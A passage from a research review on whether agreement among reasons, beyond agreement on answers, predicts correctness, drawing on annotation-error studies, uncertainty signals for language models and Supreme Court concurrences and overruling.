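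The 500 items had received 878 different labels, of which 14.7% were errors by this definition. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from most to least suspicious and scored the rankings by *average precision*. They calculated the share of errors among the labels up to and including each error, then averaged those shares. If the only two errors are ranked first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 75%.

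| How the labels are ranked | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% |
| Fewest of the four raters chose the label | 40.8% |
| Fewest approvals per explanation from the other raters | 42.2% |
| Fewest approvals in total | 46.5% |
| Fewest raters, with ties broken by approvals | 47.8% |
| Fewest raters, with ties broken by 100 other people's labels | 49.8% |
| Fewest raters, with ties broken by a small model trained on the labels | 50.4% |

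Total approvals predict correctness better than the number of raters who chose a label, but this comparison overstates the value of the explanations. A label chosen by four raters has four explanations and can receive 12 approvals, while a label chosen by one can receive only three, so the total largely reflects how many raters chose the label. Approvals per explanation mostly avoid this problem, and they predict correctness only slightly better than the number of raters.

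Breaking ties is a better test of the added-information claim because it compares only labels that the same number of raters chose. Approvals raised the score from 40.8% to 47.8%, so judgments about reasons did add something to the vote. But labels from 100 crowd workers added at least as much, and so did the small model, which had no access to explanations. Both provide a second opinion on the label, and approvals may have helped for the same reason. These rankings test approval of reasons rather than agreement on them, because none measures how similar the raters' explanations were.

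Language models could make this kind of review cheaper. GPT-4 scored the same explanations, and using its scores to break ties gave 47.4%, almost the same as using human approvals. *EVADE* (2025) has models both write and judge explanations for the VariErr items.

The way errors are defined weakens all these results. The raters reconsidered their own explanations after reading everyone else's, so a rater in the minority may have given way to the majority. One item pairs a text about newspaper inserts that might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One rater chose "contradiction" but later withdrew the explanation, so the label counts as an error, even though two of the other three raters still approved it.

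In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) show that results depend heavily on how an error is defined. When they defined an error in VariErr as a departure from the consensus label, the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items. When they defined it as an explanation that its writer later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items, and differences between raters mattered much more. Some of the ninefold increase results from the method, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. But raters can also depart from the consensus on an ambiguous item without later rejecting their explanations, so a signal that predicts one kind of error may not predict the other.

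### Experts who notice different things

Experts often give different reasons because they notice different things. Fiske and Fogg (1990) found that peer reviewers of the same paper tended to raise different criticisms without contradicting each other. A measure of matching reasons would score these reviewers as disagreeing, even though their different criticisms may strengthen a shared recommendation. But a paper has no answer key, so peer review can't easily show whether editors should put more trust in a recommendation that reviewers support for different reasons.

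Fingerprint comparison would allow a cleaner test, because researchers who collect the prints themselves know whose they are and don't need another panel's opinion to tell whether a match is correct. Examiners can mark the ridge features that led them to match two prints, so researchers could compare the features marked in correct matches with those marked in mistaken ones.

The TREC data could also support a first test on unanimous errors, because Kutlu and colleagues (2018) published the workers' judgments and passages. All five workers agreed on about 1,870 pages and contradicted TREC on about 100 of them. The researchers sided with the workers on 59% of such pages they inspected, so the workers were perhaps wrong on 40 of the 100. Comparing how much the workers' passages overlap on those errors and on pages they unanimously judged correctly would show whether overlap can help detect errors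 that the vote does not reveal. Relevant and irrelevant pages would need separate comparisons, and 40 errors would be enough to detect only a large difference.

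## Testing the signal on language models

Language models have already been given the kind of test that the TREC judgments would allow, which compares reasons on known unanimous errors. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues recorded every answer and rationale from a published medical question-answering system. The system draws eight samples from one model. If the answers differ, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and draws eight more. It stops when all eight agree or after eight rounds. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

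| Benchmark | Unanimous in the first round | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedXpertQA, the system did little better than guessing, yet all eight samples gave the same answer on more than a quarter of the questions. The error rate among unanimous answers also depends on the model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model of the same size, got only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers wrong.

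### Scoring agreement among eight rationales

Wang and colleagues call their measure of agreement on reasons *rationale semantic entropy*, but it is really an average of entailment probabilities, and a higher score means more agreement. A program looks at the last five sentences of each rationale and keeps up to three that contain a cue such as "therefore", "correct" or "most likely". If it finds no cue, it keeps the final sentence. This extract is the sample's concluding claim. A model trained on natural language inference then estimates e(i, j), the probability that claim i entails claim j, and the score is

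RSE = the average of min(e(i, j), e(j, i)) over all pairs of samples.

If one claim entails another with probability 0.9 but the reverse entailment has probability 0.2, the pair scores 0.2. Eight samples make 28 pairs. The name comes from an earlier version that sorted the claims into groups and computed a true entropy, but predicted errors slightly less well.

On unanimous questions, the score had an AUROC of 0.587 for MedQA and 0.613 for MMLU-Pro medicine. Counting votes gives exactly 0.5 on these questions, so agreement on reasons added information that the vote lacked. As Wang and colleagues had predicted, the reasons agreed more closely when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

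But the signal is weak. If reasons matched for 80% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a yes-or-no measure of whether they match would have an AUROC of 0.587. With only 100 errors in the MedQA sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.65.

The score also uses very little of the reasoning. CARA compares every step, but this score compares only conclusions, which often just restate the answer. In the paper's worked example, the extracted claim is that option C best describes the main function of the antibody dimeric IgA, with no reason given. If eight rationales for atropine named eight different drug targets but all ended "therefore atropine is the best choice", the score would be close to 1.

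Wang and colleagues made this choice because full rationales are too long for the entailment model, and rationales about the same question share so much vocabulary that they look alike even when they conflict. But the AUROC of 0.587 may reflect how consistently a model words its conclusions more than whether its reasons agree. Comparing the mechanisms themselves could give a higher or lower AUROC.

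One of the paper's cases also conflicts with its theory that samples sharing an error have no common reason for it. A patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke develops a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia. All eight samples gave the cause as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, which commonly causes pneumonia caught outside hospital. They all relied on how common it is, and none took into account that the patient had fallen ill in hospital, where *Staphylococcus aureus*, the correct answer, is a more likely cause. The samples shared both a misconception and the reason for it, so a good measure of agreement on reasons would have made the wrong answer look more reliable.

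### Challenging a unanimous answer

A different test in the same study did catch the pneumonia error. The model first writes search queries for evidence against its own unanimous answer. The system retrieves up to eight documents, and the model uses them to answer again eight times. It is instructed to re-examine its answer but change it only if the evidence warrants it. In the pneumonia case, one query asked about *Staphylococcus aureus* in hospital-acquired pneumonia, and all eight samples switched to the right answer. In the antibody case, the original answer was correct, and all eight samples kept it.

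The error signal is the *keep rate*, the share of the eight samples that keep the original answer. Its AUROC on unanimous questions was 0.642 for MedQA, 0.638 for MMLU-Pro medicine and 0.729 for MedMCQA. It outperformed the rationale score on both benchmarks for which the paper reports both measures. However, the keep rate is another vote on the answer, taken after the samples have received new evidence, and does not compare reasons.

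A model might change its answer simply because someone questioned it. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the challenge on the 746 unanimous MedQA questions with different documents and instructions. The table shows how often the majority switched from the original answer.

| What the samples received | Wrong answers overturned | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and an instruction to re-examine | 14.0% | 4.2% |
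| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated documents and an instruction to re-examine | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| An instruction to re-examine, without documents | 0% | 0% |

The content of the documents therefore caused nearly all the changes. The full challenge overturned 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones. About a third of the overturned answers were wrong, so they were worth rechecking. But 86 errors remained, and 12.2% of the answers that passed the challenge were wrong, barely less than the original 13.4%. The keep rate does somewhat better than this yes-or-no version because it also records partial changes, such as three samples switching out of eight.

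How readily answers change depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones. The challenge is also slow, adding a median of 114 seconds per MedQA question to the 72 seconds needed for the initial answer.

### What the rationales add to other signals

Someone choosing a warning signal needs to know whether comparing reasons adds anything to methods that take less computation. One of these is *likelihood*, the average log-probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. Computing it requires access to the model's probabilities but no further sampling. The table compares the signals on MedQA questions where the answers were unanimous.

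| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Any count of votes | 0.500 |
| Agreement among concluding claims | 0.587 |
| Confidence that the model states when asked | 0.599 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.602 |
| Keep rate after counter-evidence | 0.642 |
| Likelihood | 0.680 |
| Keep rate and concluding claims | 0.685 |
| Keep rate, concluding claims and likelihood | 0.730 |

Likelihood was the best single signal, and agreement among concluding claims was no better than asking the model how confident it was. However, adding the claims to the keep rate raised the AUROC by 0.043 on MedQA and 0.050 on MMLU-Pro medicine. This is the study's best evidence that rationales contain information of their own. Wang and colleagues don't report likelihood combined with the claims alone, so it is unclear whether the claims would improve on likelihood without the slow counter-evidence test.

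Likelihood needs to be checked before it is used to predict correctness. Its AUROC was 0.400 over all MedQA questions, including those on which the samples at first disagreed, so wrong answers tended to have higher likelihoods than right ones.

Wang and colleagues also turned the keep rate and the concluding claims into a rule for deciding when to trust a unanimous answer. They set the rule's cutoff on half of the questions, using a statistical test to establish with 95% confidence that no more than 15% of accepted answers would be wrong. They applied the cutoff to the other half and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The rule accepted 55.3% of unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong.

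Of every 1,000 unanimous answers, the rule accepts 553, of which about 50 are wrong, and withholds 447, of which about 84 are wrong. A doctor reviewing the withheld answers would find an error in roughly one of every five. The reduction in errors is useful for a hospital that can review nearly half of its unanimous answers, but that much review would be expensive elsewhere. The rule could not guarantee an error rate of 10% until the researchers added more questions for setting the cutoff, and even then it accepted only 22% of answers. It also worked unevenly. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of unanimous answers were wrong, and 19.1% of accepted ones still were, although these figures come from only 42 questions.

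### Results over all questions

Wang and colleagues built a *process score* for all questions, unanimous or not, from 34 features that describe how the votes, rationales and retrieved documents changed from round to round. The score's AUROC on MedQA was 0.696, which they compare with 0.512 for the final vote. But the system keeps going until its samples agree, so the final vote is nearly always unanimous and can hardly predict correctness. A fairer comparison is with the entropy of the first-round answers, which measures how widely the eight initial votes were spread.

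| Model and benchmark | Process score | Entropy of first-round answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 0.696 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro medicine | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 0.659 | 0.641 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, MedQA | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, MMLU-Pro medicine | 0.701 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 0.825 | 0.790 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro medicine | 0.782 | 0.744 |

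Except on Llama, the process score barely beats a simple measure of how much the answers varied, and in one case it does slightly worse.

The rationales account for part of this small gain. Without the rationale features, Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.014 on MedQA, 0.030 on MMLU-Pro medicine and 0.014 on MedMCQA. Removing any other group of features changed it by at most 0.010, and often raised it, so the rationale features were the only group that the others could not replace. But without them, the process score's AUROC on MMLU-Pro medicine was 0.674, well below the 0.703 from answer entropy alone, which suggests that many of the other features added noise. The paper doesn't compare answer entropy with and without the rationale score, which would have been the most informative comparison.

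All three models have 8 billion parameters and ran inside the same system, and every question was multiple choice. Free-text questions could give different results, because samples that share an error would no longer be limited to a short list of wrong answers.

### Comparing reasoning with answers directly

The closest thing to a direct test of the stand-alone claim uses free-text answers. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Their method, RACE, takes a model's main response to a factual question, draws five more samples and combines four scores. One score measures how much the answers vary. Another measures whether the reasoning is consistent:

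S = Σ_j w_j × (the average probability that a sample's reasoning contradicts step j of the main response).

The weight w_j is larger for steps that matter more to the answer, and a higher S means less consistent reasoning. S is a sensible measure of agreement between reasons because it is based on contradictions, so two compatible lines of reasoning don't count as disagreement. The other two scores measure how well the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers and how much of the original working was irrelevant to the answer.

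The table gives AUROCs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Answers alone | Reasoning alone | All scores except reasoning consistency | All four scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.776 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.761 | 0.786 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.762 | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.797 |
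| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.752 | 0.779 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.790 | 0.810 |

Consistent reasoning predicted correctness better than consistent answers for all five models, with an average score of 0.773 versus 0.756. Adding it to the other three scores combined raised the average from 0.764 to 0.790, so it provided information beyond the vote.

Both results have limitations. The margins for the two smallest models are only 0.005, and the comparison covers a single set of questions. The reasoning score may also partly reflect whether the answers agree. Before comparing the samples, RACE uses a small model to condense each one's working into the few steps that lead to its answer. If two samples give different answers, their condensed steps will often contradict each other simply because the answers differ. An analysis of only the questions where every sample gave the same answer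 would have removed this effect, but Wang, Su and colleagues don't report one.

The condensing step was essential. When the researchers compared the main response with the samples' original working, the AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 across six reasoning models and four sets of questions. Agreement on answers did better in all 24 comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.89. Long working contains guesses and abandoned ideas, which can conflict whether or not the answer is right.

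Other measures have the opposite problem and show agreement where there is none. A single wrong step can make a solution incorrect while leaving almost all of its text unchanged. Liu and colleagues computed embeddings of full solutions to the AIME 2025 maths problems. Of the 403 pairs they compared with different final answers, 76.4% had a similarity above 0.95. For one geometry problem, three solutions gave the answers 504, 48 and 424, of which only 504 is correct, yet every pair of these solutions had a similarity of at least 0.997.

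### Methods that score something else

Several confidence methods use the words "reasoning" and "consistency" without measuring whether reasons agree. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores a single response. It estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, then adjusts the estimate using a second model's judgments of whether each step is supported, coherent and useful. "Consistency" here means that the steps of one rationale fit together. With Llama-3.1-8B, ChainUQ had an AUROC of 0.759 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.749 for the best competing method. None of the competing methods counted votes across samples, so the result doesn't show whether ChainUQ predicts correctness better than agreement on answers does.

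*Prefix consistency* measures whether an answer comes back. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut off a model's working three quarters of the way through and had the model finish it again. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B returned to its original answer 66.0% of the time if that answer was right and 22.3% of the time if it was wrong. Giving more weight to answers that come back can therefore rescue a correct minority. Suppose that only two answers are possible, that a sample is right with probability p, and that right and wrong answers return at rates r_C and r_W. With enough samples, the weighted vote is right if p × r_C exceeds (1 − p) × r_W, which means

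p > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

With the rates above, the threshold for p is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary majority vote. Real problems usually have more than two possible answers, so the gain in practice will differ.

Iwase and colleagues compared their method with agreement on answers. In most settings, the weighted vote reached the same accuracy as majority voting with fewer generated tokens, and the median reduction was 4.6-fold. Prefix consistency also had the highest AUROC of the confidence signals they tested in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. But they calculated AUROC separately for each problem and used only problems with at least one right and one wrong sample. The scores therefore measure how well a signal distinguishes right samples from wrong ones when the samples disagree, and exclude cases where every sample makes the same mistake.

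In *Cycles of Thought*, Becker and Soatto weighted explanations by how well they follow from the question, and they also compared this method with agreement on answers. The better of its two versions had an average AUROC of 0.802 with GPT-3.5 and 0.859 with GPT-4, compared with 0.789 and 0.801 for counting votes. With GPT-3.5, however, both versions did worse than counting votes on physics questions. Most of the method's improvement came from recording the probabilities that the model gave to every option after each explanation, rather than from judging the explanations. Weighting GPT-3.5's votes by the plausibility of each explanation lowered the average from 0.789 to 0.767.

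Graph-based methods do compare reasons with one another. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (2025) turns each sampled explanation into a graph of connected steps and measures how many changes it would take to turn one graph into another. Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHEVAL*, use a faster approximation and define the similarity of two graphs as

β × (similarity of their conclusions) + (1 − β) × exp(−γ × d²),

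where d is the distance between the graphs and β and γ are constants. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives an overall distance, and the coherence of a set of samples is 1 / (1 + the average distance). The two correct samples in one example, which both advise plugging in a laptop with a nearly empty battery, are only 0.10 apart. Pairs that include a sample advising the user to dim the screen average 0.50. Since the formula includes the similarity of conclusions, part of this gap comes from the answers themselves.

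Revalor and colleagues found that lower coherence went with less faithful reasoning in 88.9% of the settings they tested. They also compared their method with majority voting, but judged the selected responses by the quality of the reasoning. Neither result shows whether agreement between graphs predicts a correct answer. Revalor and colleagues also point out that the earlier graph method weakens when a model confidently repeats the same flawed reasoning. Their own coherence score seems to have the same problem, because identical graphs have a distance of 0 and a coherence of 1, whether the reasoning is right or wrong.

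### Panels of different models

Agreement on reasons might be more informative when the models come from different developers. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 MedQA questions to six such models and asked each to list the clinical concepts behind its answer. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time. On average, only 8.8% of the concepts listed by either model in a pair appeared on both lists. One pair, MiniMax and MedGemma, agreed on 94% of answers but shared just 9.3% of concepts.

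Bolla and colleagues conclude that consensus between models should count as confirmation only when they agree on both the answer and the concepts. But the low overlap between the models' concept lists may come mostly from how it was measured. When the same model answered the same question ten times, its lists overlapped by only 3–13%, about as much as lists from two different models. The measure may well have counted phrases such as "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as separate concepts. The study also doesn't report whether pairs of models that shared more concepts were more often right, so its recommendation remains untested.

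Most other work on mixed panels compares answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second, more accurate model assigns to the first model's answer. On general-knowledge questions, this measure had an AUROC of 0.56–0.90 across 13 pairs of small models. Checking whether the two models agreed gave 0.61–0.84 and was the better signal for eight of the pairs. This agreement check also beat the spread of ten samples from the first model in every case, partly because of the second model's greater accuracy.

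In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu applied cross-model agreement to programming, counting two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs from the same inputs. Programs from a unanimous panel passed further tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel split. Liu deliberately disregarded whether the programs used the same method to reach those outputs. A follow-up could easily compare the methods too, and test whether unanimous programs are more reliable when their code is similar or when it differs.

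Some evidence suggests that rationales from different models are useful in other ways. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had one model read the answers and rationales of several others and give a final answer. They report that this was more accurate than a majority vote on the answers. Agreement between the rationales may have played no part in this, since the reading model might have identified which rationales were sound or solved some of the questions itself.

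### Stronger models

There is little evidence from larger models. The largest model in the RACE study was DeepSeek-R1. On that model, the four scores combined beat the answer score by 0.007 to 0.066, depending on the question set, but Wang, Su and colleagues don't give a separate result for reasoning consistency. Becker and Soatto's study used GPT-4, and the work on prefix consistency used GPT-OSS-120B. Both models were also much larger than those in *Unanimously Wrong*, but neither study compared reasons with one another.

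The signal may become more or less useful as models improve. In a small exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. If the models also share the misconceptions behind these errors, matching rationales would be weaker evidence that an answer is correct. But a stronger model may explain right answers more consistently, which would make the signal more useful.

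Testing the signal will take large sets of questions, because better models make fewer unanimous errors. At Qwen3-8B's error rate on MedQA, 746 unanimous answers were enough to find 100 errors. It would take about 1,600 at HuatuoGPT's rate of 6.2%, and about 20,000 for the mixed panel that Liu tested on MATH-500, where only 0.5% of unanimous answers were wrong. Harder questions would produce more errors, but a signal that works on expert-level questions may not work on the routine ones that a panel mostly answers.

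## Reading separate opinions in courts

The US Supreme Court has published thousands of decisions that show both how the justices voted and where their reasons differed, enough to test for a weak signal. But there is no independent record of which decisions were correct. Researchers have therefore asked whether decisions with divided reasoning last as long as others, or whether other courts follow them as readily. Both measure how a ruling fares later, and a ruling can fare badly for reasons unrelated to its correctness.

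### Votes, opinions and holdings

The nine justices vote on who wins a case and then write or join opinions explaining why. If at least five join one opinion, it is the *majority opinion*, and lower courts must follow its reasoning. A justice who supports the result may also write a *concurrence*. *Modeling Narrowest Grounds* (Stearns 2021) distinguishes two kinds. In a simple concurrence, the justice joins the majority opinion and adds something to it. In a concurrence in the judgment, the justice accepts the result but not the reasoning. When five or more justices agree on the result but no opinion gets five votes, lawyers call the case a *plurality decision*. The plurality opinion is the one with the most votes among those supporting the result.

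Counting votes on the result can hide a deep split over the reasons. *Sackett v. EPA* (2023) concerned which wetlands a federal water law protects. All nine justices agreed on the result, but four rejected the majority's test, which requires a wetland to have a continuous surface connection to protected waters. Adam Feldman, writing for the legal news site Above the Law, notes that one database records the vote as 5–4 and another as 9–0. He also found that concurrences have become more common, from 0.39 concurring votes per majority opinion in 1946 to 1.23 in the term that ended in 2023.

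A plurality decision leaves lower courts without an agreed reason to apply to the next case. Under the rule in *Marks v. United States* (1977), they follow the "position taken by those Members who concurred in the judgments on the narrowest grounds". *Marks* concerned an earlier obscenity case in which the justices who voted to protect a publication disagreed about how far that protection should extend. *Precedent on Precedent* (Varsava, 2020) explains that Justice Brennan's opinion, with only three votes, counted as the narrowest because its standard protected the least material.

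The rule works well when the opinions form a scale like this one. Stearns argues that the rule can't identify a narrowest opinion when the justices disagree along more than one dimension. The Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can't Agree?* describes another objection, that some ways of applying the rule can make an opinion binding even though most justices disagreed with it. *Marks* also settles only which reasoning has authority, and the narrowest reasoning may not be the soundest.

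### Stand-ins for error

The Court comes closest to admitting an error when it overrules one of its own decisions. Usually, though, different justices are by then judging the work of their predecessors. When the Court overruled two recent decisions in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), Justice Marshall objected in dissent that all that had changed was "this Court's own personnel". According to Benjamin and Vanberg, in *Judicial Retirements and the Staying Power of U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, the Court has overruled a decision without a change in membership only four times in its history. (That figure is less striking than it sounds, because precedents often stand for decades and some justices will have left by then anyway.)

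*Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Spriggs and Hansford, 2001) measured how much politics matters by scoring justices from 0 to 100 on how often they voted for the liberal outcome. The risk that a decision would be overruled rose by 4.4% for each point of distance between the justices behind it and the current Court, so a ten-point gap raised the risk by about half.

Some mistaken decisions also survive because the justices prefer to leave them alone. If the Court misreads a statute, Congress can amend it, whereas correcting a constitutional ruling usually takes a constitutional amendment or a new decision by the Court. Spriggs and Hansford found that the risk of overruling was 48.2% lower for decisions about statutes, but this does not mean the Court reads statutes twice as accurately as it reads the Constitution.

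A close vote can also help cause the overruling it is used to predict. In *Payne*, Chief Justice Rehnquist defended the overruling partly by noting that the earlier cases had been decided "by the narrowest of margins". If justices feel freer to overrule a decision because it was 5–4, the vote margin will predict overruling even if close decisions are no more likely to be wrong. Concurrences could have the same effect by giving later lawyers an argument against the majority opinion.

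Negative treatment by later courts is more common than overruling but harder to interpret. Researchers get data on it from *Shepard's Citations*, a commercial service whose lawyers record whether each later opinion followed, criticized, limited or distinguished a precedent. A court distinguishes a precedent when it holds that the precedent doesn't govern the case at hand. A judge may do this to avoid applying a rule or because the facts are different.

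Lower courts also resist precedents for political reasons, since appeals judges don't want the current Supreme Court to reverse them. Benjamin and Vanberg found that appeals courts criticized, questioned or limited a decision more often as the justices who had joined it retired. By the time all of those justices had retired, the predicted yearly number of such treatments had risen about ninefold for a unanimous decision and about threefold for a 5–4 decision. These estimates control for the decision's age and for ideological change on the Court. The opinion's reasoning stayed the same, so much of the resistance must have come from something else.

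Appeals courts also tend to follow their own earlier rulings. Westerland, Segal and colleagues found in *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* that when a circuit (one of the regional appeals courts) had never treated a precedent positively, the chance that its next treatment would be positive was 43%. After ten positive treatments, the chance was 64%. Ten favourable rulings from one circuit are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

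Even a court that complies with a precedent may not accept its reasoning. Johnson (1987), in *Law, Politics, and Judicial Decision Making*, recorded lower courts' reactions to a precedent's holding and to its reasoning separately and found that the two were not highly correlated. Hitt (2016), in *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy*, argues that simple citation counts measure a precedent's relevance better than its legal authority. Rosenthal and Yoon found that the number of dissenting justices had no significant effect on later citations of the majority opinion, but this result may reflect the limits of citation counts more than the effect of dissent.

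### Concurrences and the life of a precedent

Spriggs and Hansford ran the most useful test, because their statistical model included both concurrences and the vote margin. They followed 5,971 decisions from the Court's 1946–95 terms, of which the Court overruled 97 within that period. For each year a decision stood, the model estimated the risk that the Court would overrule it. They controlled for ideological distance, the decision's statutory or constitutional basis, its legal complexity, its earlier treatment by the Court, the number of original justices still serving, the views of Congress and the president, and the decade.

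Each additional concurrence was associated with a 22.4% higher risk of overruling. Compared with a more comfortable but divided vote such as 7–2, a one-vote majority was associated with a 53.6% higher risk and a unanimous vote with a 46.9% lower risk. Concurrences predicted overruling even with the vote held fixed, which supports the claim that agreement on reasons adds information about how durable a decision is.

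The vote was still the stronger signal. Effects multiply in this model, so two concurrences raise the risk by 50% (1.224² = 1.50), about as much as a one-vote majority does. With three, a unanimous decision would carry about the same risk as a 7–2 decision with none (0.531 × 1.224³ = 0.97). Few decisions have that many, and none had more than three in the random sample of 500 that Westerland and colleagues drew.

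These percentages also apply to a very small risk. An average decision from the 1940s had a 97.1% chance of still standing after 50 years. By the same model, one extra concurrence would lower that chance to about 96.5%, and three would lower it to about 94.7%. Someone who disregarded every decision with three concurrences would mostly be disregarding decisions that the Court never overruled.

The 22.4% figure may be too low because the model holds the Court's earlier negative treatment of a decision fixed. The risk of overruling rose by 57.4% with each instance of such treatment, so if concurrences encourage it, the model omits part of their effect. But the figure may also be too high, because hard and divisive questions can produce both divided reasoning and later reversals. Williams (2017), in *Questioning Marks*, notes that plurality decisions often occur in cases on which public opinion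 is sharply split, such as abortion and capital punishment. Spriggs and Hansford measured complexity by counting the issues and legal provisions in a case, which would not fully capture how hard or divisive the questions were.

Results from the appeals courts conflict. Benjamin and Vanberg studied 5,813 majority opinions from 1953 to 2012 and found that those with more concurrences received a greater number of strongly negative treatments, while those with larger majorities received fewer. They say earlier work, including a 2009 study by Corley, established that such features affect how lower courts treat a decision. But Westerland and colleagues examined 10,198 treatments of their 500 decisions and found slightly better compliance with decisions that had more concurrences.

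| Study | Outcome | More concurrences | The vote or dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spriggs and Hansford | The Supreme Court overrules the decision | Risk 22.4% higher for each | Risk 53.6% higher for a one-vote majority, 46.9% lower for unanimity |
| Benjamin and Vanberg | Appeals courts criticize, question or limit it | More often | Less often for larger majorities |
| Westerland and colleagues | Appeals courts comply, stay neutral or deviate | Odds of a more favourable treatment about 7% higher for each | No detectable effect of the number of dissenting opinions |

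The studies may conflict because they define resistance differently. Most of the deviations that Westerland and colleagues counted were cases of distinguishing a precedent, which Benjamin and Vanberg left out of their strongly negative category. A concurrence could make appeals courts more willing to criticize a decision without making them distinguish it more often. The conflict could also be due to chance, because the estimate in favour of compliance is only twice its standard error and the 10,198 treatments are not independent. Results for the vote margin are also mixed, as Benjamin and Vanberg found that appeals courts attacked decisions with larger majorities less often but also explicitly followed them less often.

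None of these studies tests whether unanimous decisions are weaker when the justices divide on the reasons, which is the comparison that matters most here. Spriggs and Hansford assume that a concurrence has the same proportional effect whatever the vote. All three studies count separate opinions without distinguishing justices who rejected the majority's reasoning from those who only added to it. They also do not test plurality decisions as a group, and Benjamin and Vanberg's sample of majority opinions excludes them. *Explaining plurality decisions* covers every case from the 1953–2006 terms, but it analyzes what leads to such decisions, not how long they last.

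### Early warnings, tactics and clutter

Legal scholars disagree about whether readers can learn anything important about a decision from its concurrences. Bennett, Friedman and colleagues (2020), in *Divide & Concur*, argue that some concurrences foreshadow legal change. They identify the *pivotal concurrence*, written by a justice who belongs to the majority but undercuts its rule. If five justices sign an opinion and one of them also writes that its rule should apply only in limited circumstances, the rule may have only four firm supporters. Lower courts are supposed to follow the majority opinion regardless, but Bennett and colleagues report that these courts often appear to follow the concurrence instead, especially in prominent constitutional cases. Litigants also learn from the concurrence which arguments might win in later cases.

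The Court's later decisions offer some support for this. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, describes how justices writing for the majority have used earlier separate opinions as templates for correcting what they regard as past errors. But predicting how the law will change is different from measuring correctness. A lower-court judge who follows a pivotal concurrence, for example, may only be predicting how one justice will vote.

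Penrose (2023), in *Legal Clutter*, replies that most concurrences are asides that confuse readers and encourage needless litigation. One of her examples is *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), in which the Court unanimously held that limits on education-related benefits for college athletes broke antitrust law. Justice Kavanaugh joined the opinion in full, then wrote five pages about compensation rules that the case didn't involve. Someone counting concurrences would treat his as a sign of division, even though all nine justices had accepted the same reasoning on the question before them.

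A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, likewise says that lower-court judges and lawyers mostly ignore concurrences that didn't supply a crucial vote, unless one contains language that suits their argument. This is compatible with Bennett and colleagues' finding, which concerns concurrences by justices whose votes the majority needed. *Concurring opinion writing on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Corley, 2010) treats a concurrence as evidence of which legal rule a justice prefers, an interpretation that also fits some concurrences better than others. If many concurrences are asides, a simple count of them is a noisy measure of disagreement on reasons, and the true effect of such disagreement could be larger than 22.4% per opinion.

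Justices can also write separately or join an opinion for tactical reasons. *The Rise of the Choral Court* describes how a justice who writes separately can stay on the winning side without the compromises that a joint opinion requires. In *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), Chief Justice Roberts and four liberal justices voted to strike down a Louisiana abortion law. According to Stearns, the four declined to join Roberts's narrower reasoning because a majority opinion based on it would have displaced a broader precedent that they wanted to keep. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, decided the same term, the four gave Justice Gorsuch a majority by joining his opinion, which rested on a close reading of the statute's text, without writing even a simple concurrence.

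*Bostock* is a harder case for measuring agreement on reasons, because the justices in the majority agreed completely on paper but may have signed reasoning they would not have chosen themselves. Agents in a debate face similar pressure to converge, but the justices negotiate in private and publish only the final version. Researchers have also studied experimentally whether a judge's written reasons are what decided the vote.

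### A result that the majorities on each issue opposed

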